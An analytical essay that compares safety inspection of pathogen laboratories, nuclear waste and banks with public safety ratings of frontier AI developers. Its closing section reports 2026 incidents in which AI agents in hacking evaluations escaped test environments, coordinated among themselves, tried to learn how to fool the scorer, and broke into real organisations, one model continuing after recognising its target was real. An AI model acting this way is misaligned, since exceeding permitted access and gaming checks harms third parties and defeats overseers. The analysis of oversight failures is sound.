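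The program also had poor information about how often inactivation failed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the program counted ten incidents of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO found 11 more. An inspector checking whether Dugway's problem was common would therefore have started with fewer than half of the incidents GAO could trace. The program's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify these incidents, so GAO concluded that the true total was unknown.

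GAO found that the program lacked consistent written criteria for handling the incidents officials did know about, according to a congressional statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *SubOversight Examines Inactivation of Dangerous Pathogens*.

In 2017 GAO examined whether inspections targeted the riskiest activities. Some experts and laboratory representatives doubted that they did, and the program had never formally assessed which activities were riskiest. In CDC's 90-day internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, officials observed that laboratories also had no standardised process for identifying their riskiest work.

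Part of the shortage was a lack of skills. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens* reported GAO's finding that APHIS had asked an expert on physical security to inspect ventilation systems. APHIS had also inspected its own laboratories at least three times in 2015. An inspector's freedom to look anywhere is of little use if she doesn't understand what she sees or works for the organisation she is inspecting.

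GAO made 11 recommendations, including one to assess the risk of activities and concentrate on the riskiest, and both departments agreed with them. The program could also draw on outside advice from Sandia National Laboratories' *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, which reviews how laboratories assess risk and how industries such as aviation and offshore drilling oversee it. The complexity score now counts inactivation, and the regulations have required a validated inactivation method since 2017.

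These changes close much of the gap, but the score mainly determines how often inspectors visit. Inspectors could go to Dugway every year and still accept a weak test if nobody calculates how many live spores it would miss. The original problem was mostly that, under the fixed criteria, a declaration of inactivation counted as a fact. An expert with more freedom might have questioned the declaration, but only one who understood both microbiology and sampling, and the program was short of specialists.

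### A drum from Los Alamos

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico buries radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work in salt deep underground. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst there and contaminated 21 people at a low level. The Department of Energy (2015) reported that its technical team had identified one drum from Los Alamos as the only source, and that the drum's contents were chemically incompatible.

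Los Alamos had packaged waste containing nitrate salts between 1979 and 2007. Staff later reopened drums that contained liquid and added absorbents. The absorbent had to be mineral to be safe, but a revised procedure called for an organic one, and workers put wheat-based cat litter in the drum that burst. Nitrate salts supply oxygen and organic matter supplies fuel, so the mixture could heat itself. The Department of Energy's *DOE Issues WIPP Radiological Release Phase II Investigation Report* states that this drum was processed in December 2013, about two months before it burst.

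WIPP's criteria banned waste that could ignite or react. World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* reports that in early 2012 Los Alamos wrongly concluded that its nitrate drums did not contain such waste. Los Alamos then certified the drum as acceptable, and WIPP relied on the certificate. At WIPP itself, an alarm redirected the air from underground through filters, but dampers that should have sealed the unfiltered route leaked, and some contaminated air got out.

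This is a simple case of interacting risks, because nitrate salts and cat litter are each fairly safe to store alone. Fixed criteria can handle it, since chemists know which substances react badly together. A chart that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 1980 sorts waste into 41 groups and marks the dangerous combinations. An inspector could not be expected to remember all 820 pairs of different groups, but can easily look them up.

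The relevant criterion was therefore sound, but Los Alamos applied it badly and controlled changes poorly. Nobody with the right knowledge stopped the change of absorbent. The accident board called the release preventable and found shortcomings among contractors and federal officials at both Los Alamos and WIPP. A rule suspending a drum's certificate after any change of ingredient until a chemist had reviewed it would have cost far less than closing WIPP for almost three years.

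The annual grade did not prevent the accident either. The Office of Science does not grade Los Alamos, which belongs to another branch of the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration. After the drum burst, that branch cut the contractor's fee for 2014 by about 90%. The penalty may have made other contractors more careful, but evaluators who judge a laboratory's performance once a year are unlikely to notice a change of absorbent between reviews.

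### Interest rates and deposits at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have some advantages over laboratory inspectors. They receive regular financial data, and they can learn from the several hundred American banks that failed after the crisis of 2008. If supervisors using their judgment still miss interacting risks, people who rate laboratories probably do too.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve gave Silicon Valley Bank separate ratings for areas such as capital, management, liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money) and interest-rate risk. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its ratings remained satisfactory. Supervisors lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022 and were planning to lower its interest-rate risk rating when the bank failed in March 2023. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar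 banks.

The bank had put much of its money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, and many came from technology companies that shared investors and heard the same rumours. Supervisors knew about both weaknesses, and the bank could have survived either one alone.

Take an invented bank that owes depositors $100 billion and has $8 billion in cash and $100 billion in bonds, which leaves $8 billion of its own capital. Let d be the fall in the price of the bonds, W the withdrawals and K the cash. To pay depositors, the bank must sell bonds once the cash runs out, and its loss on those sales is

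L = d × (W − K) / (1 − d).

If bond prices fall by 15% and nobody withdraws money, the bank can keep the bonds until they repay in full, and it records no loss. If depositors withdraw $60 billion while prices are steady, it sells $52 billion of bonds at full price and loses nothing. If both happen, it loses 0.15 × 52 / 0.85, or about $9.2 billion, which is more than its capital.

One weakness can also set off the other. After the fall in prices, the invented bank's cash and bonds are worth $93 billion, less than it owes. A depositor who works this out has good reason to withdraw their money before others do. At Silicon Valley Bank, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, shortly after the bank announced a loss on selling bonds. A supervisor who gave a moderate score to interest-rate risk and another to deposits would have missed this connection, just as the scores for Alder and Birch did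 not reflect their shared contractor.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers for failing to handle basic interest-rate and liquidity risk, and it also blamed its own supervisors. According to its summary of the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and when they did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. The Federal Reserve also blamed weaker rules for banks of this size, which had allowed the bank to leave unrealised losses on many of its bonds out of its official capital.

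In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critical witness put more of the blame on the ratings themselves. He argued that the rating frameworks were "by design highly subjective" and that the bank's ratings often bore no relationship to its actual risks. He also said supervisors knew the bank was breaking standards on liquidity and risk management but failed to enforce them. If he is right, stricter rules might not have helped much, because officials were not applying the existing ones.

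Both accounts are plausible, and the same remedy would address both. A fixed test comparing the market value of the bank's assets with its deposits could have forced a response months earlier, as a binding risk threshold would have at Davis-Besse. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended something close to this, guidance requiring supervisors to consider financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks. Judgment would still be useful, because the test would not show that so many depositors were likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

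### The four failures compared

| Failure | Earlier official conclusion | Weaknesses that combined | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirbright, 2007 | Defra licensed the work | Live virus in waste, broken drains, heavy rain, lorries moving soil | Responsibility for the shared drains, and failure to act on a warning |
| Dugway, found in 2015 | The program kept Dugway registered | Incomplete inactivation, a weak test, trusting recipients, poor incident reports | Gaps in fixed criteria |
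| Los Alamos and WIPP, 2014 | Los Alamos certified the drum and WIPP accepted it | Nitrate salts, organic absorbent, wrong classification, leaking dampers | A sound criterion wrongly applied, and poor control of changes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Satisfactory ratings until 2022 | Falling bond prices, uninsured deposits, connected depositors | Judgment that was slow to connect risks and to act, with weakened rules |

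These failures don't show that either checklists or judgment is better overall. At Pirbright and Silicon Valley Bank, officials had been told about important weaknesses and did too little, so a deadline with an automatic penalty would have helped more than a better inspection. At Dugway and Los Alamos, the paperwork described live spores as dead and a dangerous drum as safe. A deadline would not have helped there, but an independent test of a few batches or drums might have exposed the error.

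### What inquiries can't show

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 by having people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told a particular outcome thought it had been more likely than those who weren't told, and people were largely unaware that the information had influenced them. An investigator who reads Merial's letter about the drains knows that it was important, but the official who received it in 2004 presumably had many other letters about repairs, most of them for buildings that did not release a virus.

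Because inquiries begin when something has gone wrong, as with a reactor lid in Ohio or the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, they also rarely show how often the same weaknesses exist without causing harm. Suppose four of the 226 organisations in the Select Agent Program have a serious accident, and inquiries find an old, unrepaired fault at all four. The inquiries' findings would be the same whether 20 or 200 of the other 222 organisations had a similar fault. If 20 did, an organisation with the fault would have had a 4 in 24 chance of an accident, or 17%, and the fault would be a valuable warning. If 200 did, the chance would have been 4 in 204, or about 2%, hardly more than for the whole group.

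Because inquiries examine only organisations that failed, they also make it hard to compare methods of inspection. If most inspectors use checklists, most failures will follow a checklist inspection, even if checklists are the best method. An inquiry can show how a method missed a particular danger, but not how often the method misses dangers. Measuring that would require examining organisations that did not fail as well. A regulator could give experts the old files of four failed laboratories and 20 similar ones that had no accident, hide the outcomes, and ask which ones they would have closed. The results would show how often the experts wrongly chose a laboratory that had no accident, as well as how often they correctly chose one that failed.

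Some investigators also had a stake in the result. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, and the Department of Energy investigated an accident that involved its own officials. Both criticised themselves, which makes their accounts more believable, but they may have been more willing to admit that they acted slowly than that their whole approach was flawed. GAO was more independent of the programs it examined, though it too was looking for weaknesses to correct.

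Nobody has counted the disasters that inspections prevented. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports in 2025 and sent 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, down from 100% in each of the previous three years. A government shutdown caused nearly all the delays. These figures measure how quickly laboratories hear about their faults, but not how much harm inspections averted.

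The program also issued two demands for immediate action in 2025. Correcting the faults behind them prevented 0.4 escapes on average if each fault had a 1 in 5 chance of causing one, but only 0.002 if the chance was 1 in 1,000. APHIS's *Publication of the 2024 Annual Report of the Federal Select Agent Program* credits more than two decades of oversight with allowing laboratories to work safely. That may be right, but laboratories might also have avoided a catastrophe for two decades under much weaker inspections.

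## How frontier AI developers are rated

Non-profit organisations produce most of the public safety ratings of frontier AI developers. Unlike laboratory inspectors, they can't enter and inspect a site, so they rely on what the companies publish or agree to tell them. Two of them use nearly opposite methods. SaferAI, a research group, scores companies' safety frameworks item by item and combines the scores with a formula. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives a panel of experts evidence about the companies and averages the experts' grades.

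### Sixty-five criteria and a formula

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI derived their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, what safeguards it uses, and who governs the process. Each criterion has a short checklist. To meet the risk tolerance criterion, a company must clearly state the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from chemical weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks.

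The scorer gives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. On risk tolerance, Meta got 75% because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Elon Musk's xAI got 50% because it gives a figure for malicious use (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

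One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores, 65 for each of 12 companies. For every score, the team published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. This material runs to more than 100,000 words. A company that thinks its score is too low can find the sentence it disputes and challenge it, much as a reactor operator can contest the numbers behind a white finding.

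The team weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance, so experts set the weights once and a formula applied them to everyone. This is what Kuncel and colleagues recommend when there are no outcomes to fit weights to. The four groups then count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for safeguards and 49% for governance, which gives

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25,

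or 34% after rounding. That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, got 24%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The item scores are more informative than these totals. All 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. None scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get round them. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. A developer can't easily dismiss that score as unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already made each of the commitments behind it.

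### Seven experts and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its 37 indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, scores on safety benchmarks, and military work. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents that became public in July. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered.

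Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets that set the companies side by side. On risk tolerance, the sheet gives OpenAI's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and xAI's much lower figures. It also gives a legal definition used in several American states, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. This resembles SaferAI's method, except that nobody scores the individual item. The reviewer reads it with everything else in the domain, decides for herself how much it matters, and gives each company one letter for the whole domain.

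The seven reviewers are academics and the head of a youth campaign group for AI regulation, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The Future of Life Institute gave them written standards for the grades and told them not to treat the legal definitions as a marking scheme. It then converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores. The reviewers therefore decided how to score and weight the indicators, but they had no say in how the domains were combined, and the institute did not ask them whether a company is safe overall.

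| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
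| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led every domain in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In 2026 it lost first place in risk assessment to OpenAI, although both companies got a C+ in that domain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's risk assessment score as 2.54.

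Small differences in the overall scores mean very little. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, while its text gives the same company a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the table is right by 0.02 of a point. Suppose that all seven reviewers graded every domain and that one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C in a single domain. Its overall score would have risen by

1 / (7 × 6) = 0.024,

which takes it to the boundary. With fewer reviewers per domain, which is how the panel actually worked, one person's opinion counts for more. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is smaller still.

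The final average also hides that all the companies did worst in existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Anthropic's D+ in this domain counts for only a sixth of its total, the same as its B+ for sharing information. If the lowest domain decided the overall grade, no company would get more than a D+ and six of the nine would fail.

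Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also doubtful measures of safety. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could decline both requests and still control its models well, though its responses may reveal its attitude.

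Mistral, which came last, objected to the criteria as a whole. The French company told the news agency AFP that they don't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that Mistral had ignored many requests to take part. Mistral has a point, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once strangers have copies of it, so it can't use some of the safeguards that earn other developers credit. But this arguably makes open release riskier, which would justify a lower grade.

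### Ratings that fall between the two

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, is a purer checklist than SaferAI's. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses about its models, and the score is the number of yeses. Raters have little to disagree about once they have found the relevant document. However, because the score measures openness, a developer would gain points for reporting that it had no safeguards but not for excellent safeguards it kept secret. The Future of Life Institute cites the 2023 and 2024 editions as a baseline for the industry's transparency.

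The rubric by Alaga and colleagues, which uses seven letter grades, is closer to an expert panel than to a checklist. Its main contribution here is a choice of three methods for applying it. A survey collects grades from many experts quickly. The AI Safety Index is most like a survey, but of a very small group. In a Delphi study, experts grade alone, see the others' grades and reasons without names, and then grade again. This would produce two sets of grades, so readers could see how far the experts disagreed before they read one another's reasons. An audit gives the graders access to the company's internal records, and is the only method of the three that could reveal whether the company does what it promises in its framework.

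AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives percentages, as SaferAI does, but draws on a wider range of evidence, including safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. Stelling and colleagues compare its results with their own. Both raters gave Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and SaferAI gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because SaferAI scored only companies' safety frameworks, and Meta's makes fairly explicit commitments. Raters that cover different attributes, as the ESG agencies do, can disagree about a company without either having made a mistake.

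SaferAI's first rating system also had the wider scope. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced the system, which graded companies out of 5 and covered their research and model reports. SaferAI later narrowed it to frameworks because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, large companies publish more than small ones, and model reports vary in depth even within one company. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer between companies of different sizes, but it penalises a developer that does good safety work and promises little.

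An older exercise shows how much the choice of criteria affects scores. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, 15 researchers scored companies on 42 policies recommended for frontier AI. The best company met 82% of them, while SaferAI's best got 34%. The two exercises assessed different documents at different times, so the companies can't be compared directly, and the gap doesn't show that AI developers became less than half as safe. The researchers also published their spreadsheet, which lets readers enter other scores and check whether a ranking depends on one disputed item. Raters can also choose not to give scores. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes what the companies' frameworks have in common. This avoids arguments about weights but leaves the reader to decide which companies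 are doing well.

### The same frameworks, graded twice

For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but had its own reviewers decide the scores. The two ratings therefore provide a useful, though unintended, comparison of SaferAI's formula with holistic judgment. Five companies with published frameworks appear in both.

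| Company | Index grade | Grade as a share of an A | SaferAI score | SaferAI score as a share of best existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 68% | 34% | 67% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 50% | 20% | 39% |
| Meta | C- | 43% | 21% | 41% |
| xAI | D | 25% | 16% | 31% |

The two orders differ only in that Google DeepMind and Meta change places. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is

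ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9,

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Five companies can come in 120 different orders, and only five of these would match SaferAI's order this well, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

The agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence that both are right. The reviewers worked under SaferAI's headings and partly from its evidence, so anything SaferAI overlooked was probably missing from the reviewers' sheets as well.

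The companies had also changed some of the documents between the two assessments. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The Index's reviewers saw version 3.2, from April 2026, and a second Anthropic document that SaferAI had left out. Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026, after SaferAI had finished, so their swap in rank may reflect those changes, or it may reflect no real difference. Before rounding, Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind by about one percentage point. Raising a company from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds 25/65, or about 0.4 points, to its total, so three such increases for Google DeepMind would have put it ahead.

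The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the paper's percentages are best read as describing the 2025 frameworks.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, and neither had changed by the time the Index's reviewers read them, so revisions can't explain why the ratings differ so much in level. The two raters gave the same OpenAI document a C+ and 33%, which in an American school would be a respectable pass and a clear fail.

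The most likely reason is that the two raters define a perfect score differently. SaferAI based its 100% on industries with decades of practice, and calls it aspirational. The last column of the table instead shows each company's score as a percentage of 51%, which is what a company would score by copying every competitor's best practice. On that scale Anthropic has 67%, almost the same as its B- when an A counts as 100%, and the other four companies differ from their grades by between 1 and 11 points. The reviewers know the industry well and may have graded partly against the best they had seen from it. However, the institute asked them to use absolute standards, and with only five companies the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

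These differences can affect decisions based on the ratings. A government department that buys only from companies with at least a C for their framework could choose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One that required at least 25% from SaferAI would have to exclude Google DeepMind. The ratings rank the companies very similarly, but they share no standard for which companies are good enough. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business readers that the Index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and the same applies to SaferAI's.

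The Index's expert panel noticed some problems that a weighted sum handles badly. A framework works only if the company defines a danger level, tests for it, and acts on the result. xAI's framework has some good threat models and thresholds, and SaferAI gave it 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analysing them, about the same as Google DeepMind. But the panel observed that nothing in the framework ties a breach of a threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". SaferAI saw the same gap and gave xAI only 10% for how it decides whether to proceed, but in a weighted sum that low mark does not reduce the credit for the thresholds.

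Anthropic's promise to pause is another example. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise that depends partly on what competitors do. One of the Index's reviewers thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In SaferAI's scheme, Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion for pausing. If the new wording reduced that to 10%, and the criterion had average weight, the company's total would drop by about 0.6 points. Few people who care about the promise would think that enough. The Index gave Anthropic a B-, the best grade in the domain, but because the reviewers' weights are unknown, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the change lowered its grade by a whole grade or not at all.

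### What the raters admit

Stelling and colleagues admit that SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. On risk tolerance, for example, OpenAI and xAI both scored at least 50% for describing the harm they want to prevent, although OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths and xAI's at just over a hundred.

A company may also ignore its own commitments. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing its test results, but it released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on capability, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published after Grok 4's release, left the limits out. SaferAI's method gave xAI no credit for the missing limits, but it could not otherwise lower the company's score for any of this. The method can also underrate a developer,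 since one with strict internal controls but a thin framework will score badly.

The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well as promises, but it admits that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It leaves out precautions that companies rarely disclose, such as what they spend to stop thieves from copying a model. It also accepts that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, as the NRC's ratings did at Davis-Besse. Missing evidence was a particular problem because reviewers treated it differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation, so each company's grade depended on which reviewers took which approach.

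Neither rater has published a figure for inter-rater reliability, though both have the data for at least a rough one. SaferAI's first scorers and its checkers could have compared their scores before discussing them, but the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal and published only the result. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which is reasonable because the field is small and a reviewer may one day need access to a company she has failed. But it means readers cannot tell whether Meta's C- for its framework came from seven reviewers who broadly agreed or from grades as far apart as B and F.

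It is also hard for raters to be independent in such a small field. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of 12, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI disclosed this, and good advice should help a client do well on the adviser's criteria. But the case shows why it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects safety or knowledge of what the rater wants. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it asked companies about their financial ties to the outside testers they use. Its reviewers found that some of that testing was less independent because developers paid for it, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

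### Whether "may consider" should cost points

SaferAI gives a lower score to a framework in which a company says it "may consider" stopping the training of a dangerous model than to one in which it says it "will" stop. This is because outsiders read a framework to learn, before a crisis arrives, what the company will do, and a company that has said only that it "may consider" stopping can carry on training without breaking its word.

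Noncommittal wording is common, especially where the stakes are highest. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used it for major steps such as pausing development, often without saying who decides. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were unjustifiable. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. SaferAI cites such phrasing as one reason for ranking Google DeepMind below Meta.

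The companies have a serious argument for keeping their discretion, because they are writing rules for models that don't exist yet. Kaplow's analysis suggests that detailed rules are not worth writing when cases change faster than anyone can revise them. A developer that promises a specific safeguard in 2025 may find by 2026 that it no longer works, and would then have to break its promise or waste effort on a useless precaution. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. They suggest that the present frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own practice than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

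Penalising vague wording may also make frameworks worse. A company can raise its score by changing "may" to "will" without changing anything it does, and the raters would find out only if it later broke the promise publicly. A more cautious company might instead delete the passage, particularly now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. A company that honestly said it had not decided would then score no better than one that said nothing.

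According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument for loosening its policy is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind competitors if it slowed down alone. A pause by the most careful company could then leave a less careful one in the lead. The older version of the policy already said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor released something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

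Whether that reasoning holds depends on the danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability and equally weak safeguards adds fairly little. Loss of control is different, because each model might escape on its own. If five developers each run a model with a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049,

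or nearly 5%. (The 1% is invented.) Each company can truthfully say that it is responsible for only a small part of the total, and the total is still almost five times what any one of them would have caused alone. A clause that lets a developer relax because others have relaxed is therefore defensible for some kinds of misuse and hard to defend for loss of control. A rater could reasonably penalise it in one part of a framework and not in the other, which neither SaferAI's general preference for firm wording nor an unexplained letter grade does.

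Firm promises have worked at least once. Anthropic reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the stricter safeguards it had committed to in advance proved feasible, and that it activated them in May 2025. It also credits the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but companies can copy a specific commitment much more easily than a statement that they will act as appropriate. Pressure from other companies also weakens commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. It also found that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, which means that no company has to pause if each waits for the others.

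It would help if raters scored the parts of a promise that can be firm separately from the parts that can't. A developer may not know which safeguard will work against next year's model, so "may consider" is fair wording there. The same wording is hard to justify for who has the authority to stop a release, how soon after a worrying test that person must decide, and whether the company will publish the reasons, because the developer knows these things already. The NRC takes roughly this approach to departures from its action matrix, allowing them but requiring officials to explain each one in writing. SaferAI already goes some way in this direction, since on some criteria it gives credit for an outside audit in place of a firm public commitment. An auditor who can see how the company used its discretion last time has better evidence than someone who has read only the wording of the commitment.

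## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the ratings

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index because, according to the Future of Life Institute, it tested its models more broadly than its competitors and used a wider range of outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Five weeks later, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) got out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

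### How a test at OpenAI got out of hand

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it gives to customers' models because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they all used an internal software service that was connected to the internet, and through it they reached both the internet and one another.

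Some of the tasks may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

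OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service, and it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders who dealt with the failure did not know how the agents had been using it. As at Davis-Besse, the people who made the decision had not seen the signs that others in the organisation had seen.

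The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July.

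OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident, and the team would still have had to act on the alert.

The technical report calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also warns that routes of attack "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", which is the problem that Alder and Birch illustrate. The second claim is more convincing. Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken control of the shared service in June, so this combination of weaknesses was not that rare.

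Most of the evidence about OpenAI's management comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at the company, but OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. It could also redact anything not public. The company's account is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe, but Forlini points out that it omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether their wording contributed.

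### Six runs out of 141,006

The wording probably did contribute at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Among 141,006 test runs, the company found six in which a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest dated from April, and all six involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

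Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company. The model had trouble reaching the invented target, found the real company and attacked it. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. A newer model stopped when it concluded that a different target was real.

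Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, but this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished.

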